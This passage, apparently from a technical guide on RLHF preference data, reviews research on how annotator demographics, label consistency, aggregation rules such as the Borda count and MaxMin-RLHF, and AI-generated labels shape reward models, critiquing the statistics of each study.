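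The differences were small but consistent across the seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's labels scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' labels than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White annotators' labels than with Black annotators'. The effects were also specific to the trait being labeled. For example, women's toxicity labels did not change emotional awareness. Training on everyone's toxicity labels lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's labels.

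The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the responses. Black annotators saw more emotional awareness in the responses than White annotators did, yet the models trained on Black annotators' labels scored lower for it. GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more like the White annotators did. Its scores agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but that doesn't show whether Black users would agree with it. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the models differ than that either one is better.

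The annotators' groups also may not have caused the difference. The subsets were the same size but may have contained different responses. The study's 138 Black annotators could have supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so many of the 1,761 responses had no rating from any of them. All seven models learned from the same subsets. Their agreement suggests that the subsets differed in some way, but that difference could have arisen by chance from which people and responses ended up in each one.

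Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that have little to do with what the annotators judged. The largest of the seven models, Qwen3-14B, answered 56.9% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test before training. Across 17 versions trained on different labels for toxicity and emotional awareness, its score ranged from 51.4% to 61.4%. Ali and colleagues could have checked for such unrelated changes by training models on random groups of annotators and measuring how much the models differed.

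The material probably makes group differences look larger than they would in ordinary preference data. An uncensored model's answers to hostile prompts about gender give annotators a lot of toxicity to disagree about. Developers typically compare responses from a model that is rarely toxic, so annotators who differ in their tolerance for insults would rarely disagree for that reason.

Technical choices affected toxicity at least as much as the annotators' gender did. The table shows how much toxicity fell with different rating scales and ways of handling disagreement. The number of labels is an estimate based on the size of the dataset.

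| Treatment of the ratings | Labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All kept, five-point scale | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| All kept, three-point scale | 5,475 | 0.225 |
| All kept except neutral, two-point scale | Fewer than 5,475 | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating per response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 250 | 0.039 |

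Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Part of that advantage may come from having three times as many labels, and the poor result for unanimous ratings is unsurprising because there were so few of them. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both produced the same number of labels. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, perhaps because an average preserves how strongly people felt. The evidence on scales is weaker because the team created the shorter scales by merging steps of the five-point one, and people might have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

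### How well existing reward models fit different groups

Most developers can't retrain a reward model on each group's labels, but they can test a finished one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models, using 493 questions from opinion surveys that the Pew Research Center had given to Americans. For each question q, the reward model scored every possible answer c as if it were a chatbot's response. Elle then turned the scores into shares:

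share of answer c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers to q)

Each model's fit to a group was scored from 0 to 1, with a higher score the closer these shares were to the group's real answers. The overall level of fit depended mostly on the model. In a similar test with PRISM, the fit to all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnicity (0.30). The models best fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved the fit.

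The study provides no evidence that Southerners without degrees labeled the training data. The survey respondents were not the reward models' annotators, and Elle did not compare the models' leanings with information about the annotators. Reward models usually start out as language models, which may have picked up opinions from ordinary text before they were trained on any preference labels. Several reward models could therefore share leanings just because they learned from similar text.

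The scoring method could also create a shared ranking. A reward model may score the answers to a survey question almost equally, because few annotators ever compare such answers. The formula then gives every answer about the same share, and the model appears to fit whichever group's opinions are most evenly divided. All such models would appear to fit the same groups best. Elle also gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not hold for newer reward models.

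Li and colleagues tested this more directly by counting how often each of nine reward models ranked two responses from a PRISM annotator's own conversations in the same order as the annotator had. For each characteristic, they compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Depending on the reward model, the gap was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location, and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

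The gaps for different characteristics aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues divided people into many more religions than genders, and some religions had few members. With many small groups, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to be large even if the model treats everyone alike. For example, one reward model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

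Many of the other gaps were significant, including most of those for location and ethnicity. But each PRISM prompt had only one annotator, so the groups judged different responses. Any reward model would agree less often with a group if its conversations happened to produce responses of nearly equal quality, or if its members labeled less consistently.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps for location may reflect where annotators live, since companies hire many of them in a few regions. This is plausible, but they had no records of who labeled each reward model's training data. Their best evidence that the data matter comes from two reward models built on the same language model, Mistral 7B, and trained on different preference datasets. The gap for religion was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other. But preference datasets usually differ in their prompts and responses as well as their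 annotators.

They also propose a correction called FaRM. Language models write answers to controversial questions as members of different groups might, and the reward model is then trained further with a two-term loss. The first term pushes it to score these answers equally, and the second keeps its parameters close to their original values. For a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, this reduced the average gap from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But the model's score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9, and its score on safety fell from 92.7 to 87.5. Giving every response the same score would satisfy the first term perfectly, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model became worse at telling responses apart.

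### The case of "delve"

The best-known claim about annotators' influence is that ChatGPT overuses "delve" because its annotators spoke varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which the word is more common. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked 21 words that ChatGPT overuses against a collection of texts from different varieties of English. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety, although the collection has only about a million words for most of them.

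They also asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without such words. The participants showed no significant preference overall. When the abstract with these words used "delve" in its first sentence, participants tended to choose the other one, possibly because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They compared Llama 3.2 3B before and after preference training to find the words that became more common. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The preference-trained version then wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, and the researchers paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. Because companies often hire annotators in the Global South, the researchers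 recruited 400 participants from English-using countries there, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing checks on whether they were reading.

The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, and it is in a simple test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Their mixed model, which accounts for repeated choices by the same people, gives weaker support. Its estimate of 0.524 is 33.2 standard errors above zero, but it should be compared with 0.5, the rate expected if people chose at random. With a standard error of about 0.016, the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, which could easily happen by chance.

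Neither experiment had a comparison group from a country such as the US or UK, so even a clear preference would not have shown that annotators in Africa or India differ from anyone else. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and suggest that the task itself may explain any preference. People skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat certain words as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

### Group averages and individual annotators

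A more general objection to all of this work is that an annotator's group is a poor guide to how they will label. Ali and colleagues found that people in the same group disagreed a great deal about toxicity. They measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, and was 0.38 among both women and men.

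The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict how individual annotators label toxic content. The researchers started with a model that had a separate component for each annotator, then added components shared by annotators with the same demographic characteristics. The additions did not significantly improve the model's predictions, which suggests that demographic information adds little once a model can learn each annotator's habits.

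A later study of sexism labels on tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance and that annotators' gender and age had no significant effect. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. Both findings can be true because most tweets were probably so clearly sexist or harmless that this difference in odds rarely changed the label. But if a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have an 85% chance.

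The main reply to the objection is that training a shared reward model is a different task from predicting one person's choice. Individual quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a tendency shared by a group does not. Suppose one group chooses the more formal of two responses 53% of the time and another group chooses it 47% of the time. Someone who knew only an annotator's group could guess their choice correctly 53% of the time. But a reward model trained on the first group's labels would score the formal response 0.12 higher than the other response, and one trained on the second group's labels would score it 0.12 lower.

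Policy training can then widen the gap if the KL penalty is weak. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both responses equally often, the best policy would write the formal one 77% of the time under the first group's reward and 23% under the second's. Real training may stop well short of this, and the effect depends on each group leaning the same way across many prompts. The example shows how annotator demographics can affect the chatbot's behavior even when they barely help predict any one annotator's choices.

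This reply works only if the difference between the groups is real, and because individuals vary, that is harder to establish than it might seem from the number of labels. Suppose the groups don't differ at all, but individuals vary in how often they choose the formal response, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 14 people in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 5.7 points, however many labels each person supplies. With 500 people in each group, it falls to about 0.9 points. A dataset like HH-RLHF, in which 28 people supplied most of the labels, therefore can't show much about demographic groups, even with anonymous identifiers on every label.

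Developers who want to personalize a chatbot should learn from each user's own choices rather than assign a reward by age or ethnicity, but they should still consider group averages when deciding whom to recruit for a single shared reward.

### A test procedure

A developer can test all three questions with one dataset if it plans for them before collecting the labels. Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 in total on the people they recruited, so a small version of the test is affordable.

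Several people from each group should label every preference pair, with the order of the responses randomized. Some annotators should label a few pairs twice, so the developer can tell lasting disagreement from inconsistency. The pairs should include ordinary prompts as well as contentious ones. If annotators write their own prompts, people from the other groups should label the resulting responses too.

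**2. Fit a mixed model with terms for items, groups and individuals.** For comparisons, the group term has to concern some feature of the responses, because "prefers response A" means nothing when the order is random. For a feature such as formality, the model could be

log-odds of choosing A over B = q + (w + g + u) × d

Here d is how much more formal A is than B, and q is A's advantage over B for all other reasons. The average annotator gives formality a weight of w, the annotator's group differs from that average by g, and the individual differs from the group by u. If u varies far more than g, most of the disagreement about formality is between individuals in the same group, but g can still be large enough to matter. The developer should choose the features in advance, correct for the number of tests, and report the results as probabilities as well as odds.

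**3. Train on matched and random subsets.** Each group's subset should contain the same pairs, the same number of people and the same number of labels per person. The developer trains one reward model on each subset and measures how much the models differ, then repeats this with the annotators shuffled into random groups of the same size. If the groups made no difference, the gap between the real groups would have a one-in-20 chance of being larger than all the gaps from 19 random shuffles. Using several starting models also helps but can't replace the shuffles.

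**4. Each reward model should be tested on annotators it was not trained on.** The developer should hold out some annotators from every group and some of the prompts, then check how well each reward model predicts those annotators' choices. This avoids relying on an AI evaluator whose preferences may be closer to one group's. The developer can also leave an entire group out of training, such as annotators from a third country, to see which reward model better predicts that group's choices.

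Suppose the last step gives these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on new labels from group 1 | Accuracy on new labels from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 68% | 64% |
| Group 2 | 66% | 66% |

In the first row, the reward model predicts group 1's labels four points better than group 2's. That gap alone doesn't show that training on group 1's labels made the difference, because group 2 may just be less consistent and therefore harder to predict. Comparing models within a column is more informative because the people and the pairs stay the same. The model trained on group 1 predicts group 1's labels two points better than the other model does, and the model trained on group 2 has the same advantage on group 2's labels. If the random shuffles rarely produce an advantage that large, the developer has good evidence that the choice of annotators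 changed the reward.

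## Checking the labels and combining annotators who disagree

Disagreements between annotators are worth preserving in the reward only if they reflect something the annotators want. Annotators have to pick a response even when they don't care which is better, and the training loss gives those choices the same weight as firm preferences. Developers should therefore check whether the labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine conflicting ones.

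### From non-attitudes to settled preferences

Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to preference labels. They describe a range from no information to a great deal, with four kinds of response along it:

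- A *non-attitude* comes from someone with no preference. The developer should drop it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions or a response the annotator misread. The remedy is to fix the task or screen annotators.
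- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and fits the person's other views.

Some PRISM annotators scored exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once, and their scores sometimes differed widely. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected cases with large differences, these proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole.

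Random answers do limited damage. Suppose 75% of annotators with a real preference choose A, but 30% of all labels are coin flips. A then wins 67.5% of the time, and its reward lead shrinks from 1.10 to 0.73, but A still ranks higher. Constructed preferences are more dangerous because something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the responses, may push many labels in the same direction.

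To look for these problems, developers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's answers on different items that involve the same value. None of these consistency checks would catch annotators who interpret the instructions differently but consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both could pass every check while answering different questions. Interviewing annotators is a better way to find that problem.

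Rewording a request greatly changed some annotators' ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot would be. On three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Some of the wording differences might matter to a reasonable person, though. Choosing between responses may also be easier to do consistently than rating requests.

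### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority judgment of whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation in their appendix repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these, 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. Removing the inconsistent half accounts for only the 17 flips, or about 11%. Drawing from a random half would probably flip some prompts too, especially those with ratings near the cutoff.

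The filter checked consistency without repeated questions, by comparing how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they would vary in a random selection of that person's ratings. An annotator who separates mild requests from serious ones within each theme therefore looks less consistent than one who rates every privacy request 20 and every self-harm request 90, even though the first may be judging more carefully.

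The filter tends to remove annotators who give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too permissive. But given how they measured inconsistency, the filter may be removing people who consider only the worst requests in each theme harmful. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would be stricter, but the data don't show that it would be more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

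It is less clear whether such a filter removes some demographic groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, ethnicity, politics and several other characteristics explained little of the variation in inconsistency, but their model of PluriHarms had only 97 annotators. It estimated that women's inconsistency was 0.044 higher than other annotators', about half the standard deviation between individuals. That difference could easily be due to chance (p < 0.1), but if it were exactly right, dropping the less consistent half of annotators would remove roughly 60% of women and 40% of men. Developers should therefore compare the mix of annotators and opinions before and after filtering.

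Repeated items are a better basis for a filter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Adding reworded items raises the overhead to an estimated 15–25%, and a full study with interviews and retests weeks later adds at least 50%. Simple repeats are better for judging a dataset than individual annotators. With 20 repeated items, an annotator who is consistent 80% of the time has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a strict cutoff would dismiss many people by chance.

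### Changes in the annotator and in the question

An annotator's preferences may also shift during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may start to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If annotators in this state are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response and produce 20% of the labels, the overall preference for it rises by three points. For two otherwise equal responses, that gives the supportive one a reward lead of 0.12.

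More annotators would not remove this bias if they all work under the same conditions. They may also provide less information than the same number of independent people would. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose two kinds of audit. A company with annotator records could test whether preferences drift as annotators work longer or see more distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Outsiders could test finished models on 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety questions. If the hypothesis is right, the models should be unusually quick to validate people in distress and slow to suggest other help, but behave normally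 on neutral prompts.

This is still a proposal. The outside test can't identify the cause, because a company might deliberately train its chatbot to respond that way. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, but GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for its DPO stage. A developer could learn more by having annotators label the same few neutral pairs at the start and end of a shift, and comparing those who spent the shift on distressing material with those who did not.

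The evidence about changing the question and the annotators' training is better, though it comes from a game rather than from chatbots. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple driving game with fixed point values, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. There are at least two sensible ways to compare them: add up the points each route collects, or judge how close the driver's decisions come to the best possible play. The second method can favor a route that collects little now but leads toward a large prize.

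Training people to use one of these standards made their labels fit it much better, with ten people in each group. When the researchers moved people to a new game, the training still worked for the simpler standard of adding up points, but not for the other, which participants found more tiring. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred shifted labels significantly toward adding up points. Asking which showed "better decision-making" did not significantly change how well the labels fit the other standard. The tests treated every label as a separate observation, so they probably make results from so few people look more certain than they are.

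The paper acknowledges that the two standards usually coincide when annotators compare single chatbot responses. But the results show that labels can change while the annotators' goals stay the same. Such training is useful when annotators are supposed to apply the designers' standard, but it would defeat the purpose of labels meant to show what the public wants.

### How one reward settles a disagreement

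Annotators can still disagree when their labels pass every check. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning then ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is its average probability of beating the other responses, across all annotators.

This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, the number of wins the reward model predicts for each response must match the number it actually gets:

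sum over opponents of σ(r(A) − r(opponent)) = sum over opponents of P(A preferred to opponent)

The predicted total on the left is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest reward. The proof assumes that the dataset compares every pair of responses equally often, that it has unlimited labels, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Real reward models only approximate this.

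For example, a share p of annotators ranks three responses A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats B with probability p and also beats C with probability p, for a total of 2p. B beats A with probability 1 − p and always beats C, for a total of 2 − p. A therefore comes first only if 2p is greater than 2 − p, so p must exceed two-thirds.

| Share ranking A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Highest reward |
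|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | A |

At 60%, B wins even though most annotators prefer A to B. B's reward is about 0.3 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that only 42% of annotators would choose A over B, when 60% do. Recruitment alone can reverse the result. If a developer hires 1,000 annotators, replacing 100 of the second type with 100 of the first makes A win.

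The choice of candidate responses matters in the same way. Without C, A would win at 60%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, weighting each opponent by how often it appears in the data. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. In one of the paper's own examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The problem remains even with unlimited data.

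Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the 60% case, A would win if just over a third of its supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B. Annotators rarely know enough to plan this, but they might plausibly try to influence a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system.

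It isn't obvious that A should win at 60%, since the other 40% of annotators rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, so B may be a good compromise. But a compromise can also please almost nobody. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average reward. Whether a compromise is good depends on how strongly people feel, which a single comparison doesn't record.

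Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators differ in unobserved ways, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the highest average utility. If annotators disagree only because of individual taste, and taste varies by about the same amount for every response, the learned ranking matches average utility under fairly weak conditions.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They scaled each person's utility from 0 to 1 and assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a number k for how closely they track utility. If each annotator labels one pair, then for every method there are populations in which the best possible average utility is at least this many times what the method achieves:

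(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

At k = 5, an annotator picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the two responses differ in utility as much as possible. The formula then gives about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees than this. Without a KL penalty, their worst-case ratio is at least about k for large k, roughly double the minimum. With a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, the ratio can grow exponentially with k. It has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, as with deliberately diverse responses like those in Community Alignment. These are worst cases and don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses.

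*Nash learning from human feedback* matches the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in a head-to-head vote. In the example, that policy would choose A at 60%, because A beats both B and C. The guarantee holds however the developer samples the pairs. But the method uses only comparisons, so it also can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

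### Options for combining conflicting preferences

Developers have several alternatives to the default. The table shows which response each alternative would favor in the example, where 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and there is no KL penalty.

| Approach | What it requires | Main drawback | Result at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, all labels kept | Preference pairs only | Depends on who and what the developer samples | B |
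| Majority vote on each pair | Several labels per pair | Erases the minority | A |
| Reweighting to a target population | Each annotator's group; its share of the population | Relies heavily on small groups | A only if the first group's target share exceeds two-thirds |
| Max-min | A reward for each group, on a shared scale | A small or careless group can dominate | B, if each step in rank counts equally |
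| Separate rewards | Enough labels from each group or person | More data, training and storage | A for 60% of users, B for the rest |

**Reweighting** gives each label a weight equal to the annotator group's share of users divided by its share of annotators. If a group supplies 5% of 1,000 annotators but makes up 20% of users, each of its labels counts four times and every other label counts 0.84 times. The weighted dataset is then about as informative as an unweighted one from 680 annotators, and 50 people account for a fifth of the total weight. Reweighting also works only if those 50 people resemble the rest of their group, which is doubtful if they all came from one vendor.

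Reweighting corrects the mix of annotators but doesn't change the voting rule. In the college admissions example, high-income students would still outnumber low-income ones after the weights matched the real student body, so the chatbot would still mention the Pell Grant too rarely. The developer can give low-income students extra weight, but that is a decision about fairness and should be made explicitly.

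**Keeping individual labels** preserves information that a majority vote discards, and Ali and colleagues found that it worked better for reducing toxicity. But if the developer feeds all the labels into a standard loss without identifying who made them, the result is still the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues show that the average reward can't be learned from anonymous labels, but that linking each label to one other from the same annotator allows an approximate correction to DPO.

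Having every type of annotator label every pair only partly solves the problem. Shirali and colleagues give a DPO-style loss that finds the right policy given enough of this data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can find the right policy while also using the other pairs. To use every pair, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

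Siththaranjan and colleagues detect disagreement without needing to know who the annotators are, using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on HH-RLHF without indicating which labels concerned helpfulness and which harmlessness. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds of label were mixed, compared with 89% for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone.

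A developer can then act cautiously where the range is wide. On prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, a standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. In another version of the model, using a score near the bottom of the predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution suits safety, but on matters of taste it would favor bland responses that nobody dislikes.

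*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect the worst-off group of annotators. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their labels. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) points out that this amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the least favorable weights, so a group's size no longer matters.

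A minority of annotators might need protection because a single reward model can predict their labels poorly. In experiments with two equally large groups of simulated annotators, a single model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's labels and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

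The evidence that max-min training fixes this is weaker. On the same two groups, its policy beat the starting model in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons, while a policy trained on a single reward with the ten-to-one mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min policy appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, and with equal groups the single-reward policy won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance. GPT-4 also both simulated the annotators and judged the results. The researchers set the number of groups to two in advance, and real annotators are unlikely to separate so neatly.

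Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that max-min depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which is arbitrary. Suppose group 1 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, while group 2 gives A 0 and B 1. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so max-min chooses B. If we shift group 1's zero point by subtracting 3 from both of its rewards, the lowest reward becomes −1 for A and −2 for B, and max-min chooses A. The same shift would not change how A and B rank by average reward across the groups.

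A developer can solve this by choosing a zero point, such as each group's average reward for the starting model's responses. Max-min then protects whichever group has gained least from training. That aim is reasonable, but it comes from the developer's choice and not from the labels. Max-min also makes the earlier checks more important. If some annotators answer carelessly, the algorithm may put them in a group of their own and keep optimizing for that group, which makes the results worse for everyone else without satisfying the careless annotators.

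**Separate rewards** avoid the conflict when each user sees only their own responses, so both types in the example get their first choice. Shirali and colleagues note that this requires knowing each user's type when the chatbot is in use, and that a single policy may be better where accuracy or safety matters more than taste. The number of labels also limits personalization. The 19 comparisons from PRISM's median annotator might show whether someone likes lists or paragraphs, but not much about their values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalizing a reward makes sense only if the person has a stable preference to learn.

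A developer can apply several of these methods to the same labels and compare how they rank the responses. If the rankings are nearly the same, the simplest method is good enough. If many responses change rank, someone has to decide whose preferences should prevail, and the developer can carry out that decision only if the dataset records who made each label.

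## Deciding which labels come from people and which from AI

Collecting several labels per pair, repeating items and recording who made each label all cost money. Many developers reduce this cost by having a language model do some or all of the labeling, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People can still write the AI annotator's instructions, label the pairs that are difficult for it, or label a random sample to measure how much its labels differ from theirs.

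### How an AI annotator produces a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a procedure that works with an ordinary language model, without training it for the task:

1. Write a prompt with instructions, the user's request and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. The instructions can simply ask which response is better, or they can set out detailed criteria like those for human annotators. Some developers add a few labeled examples.
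2. If desired, ask the model to explain the strengths of each response, then add its explanation to the prompt.
3. Ask for the better response. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the developer can compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one.
4. Swap the two responses, ask again and average the results. Many models, especially small ones, favor a response because of its position.
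5. Train the reward model on the averages.

Suppose the model gives response A a probability of 70% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, and the training loss for the pair is

loss = −0.55 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.45 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is smallest when A leads by 0.20, the same lead that A would get if 55 of 100 people chose it. Recording only the winner would discard the 55% and push A's lead as high as the reward model allows. But the 55% measures the AI's confidence, not how many people would choose A. People might be almost unanimous about a pair on which the AI's confidence is near 50%, or evenly split on one where it is near 100%.

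Lee and colleagues measured how often an AI's choice matched a human annotator's. With the best prompts, Google's PaLM 2 Large matched 78% of human labels on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 matched 63%, while asking for an explanation and giving detailed instructions together raised agreement by about two percentage points. Labeled examples helped only with harmlessness.

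The AI agreed with human annotators on 78% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. People agree with one another on 73–77% of the summary pairs and would probably agree more often on the high-confidence ones too, so comparing the two figures favors the AI.

### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which Liu and colleagues summarize in their survey of RLHF. A model trained only to be helpful wrote responses, criticized them using written principles, and revised them. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the revisions, then had it write pairs of responses. An AI annotator chose between the responses in each pair, and Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of these choices and human labels. Because of this mixture, the project could not show whether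 AI labels were as good as human ones.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison directly. They took existing pairs of responses with human labels, had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Both policies began as the same small model. Human evaluators, who did not know the labels' origin, then judged the results:

| Task and measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
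|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when comparing the two policies directly. The AI labels did better on harmlessness, but evaluators rated only whether each response was harmless, so a policy could have scored well by being evasive. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds together worked no better than training on human labels alone.

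They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the AI annotator score each new response from 1 to 10 during policy training. With the small PaLM 2 as annotator, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's responses and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. But this method requires running the AI annotator throughout training.

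The UltraFeedback dataset, also from 2023, made AI labels easy for other developers to reuse. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers turn these scores into preference pairs by matching the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The dataset's preferences are therefore GPT-4's, even when later papers use them as a substitute for human preferences.

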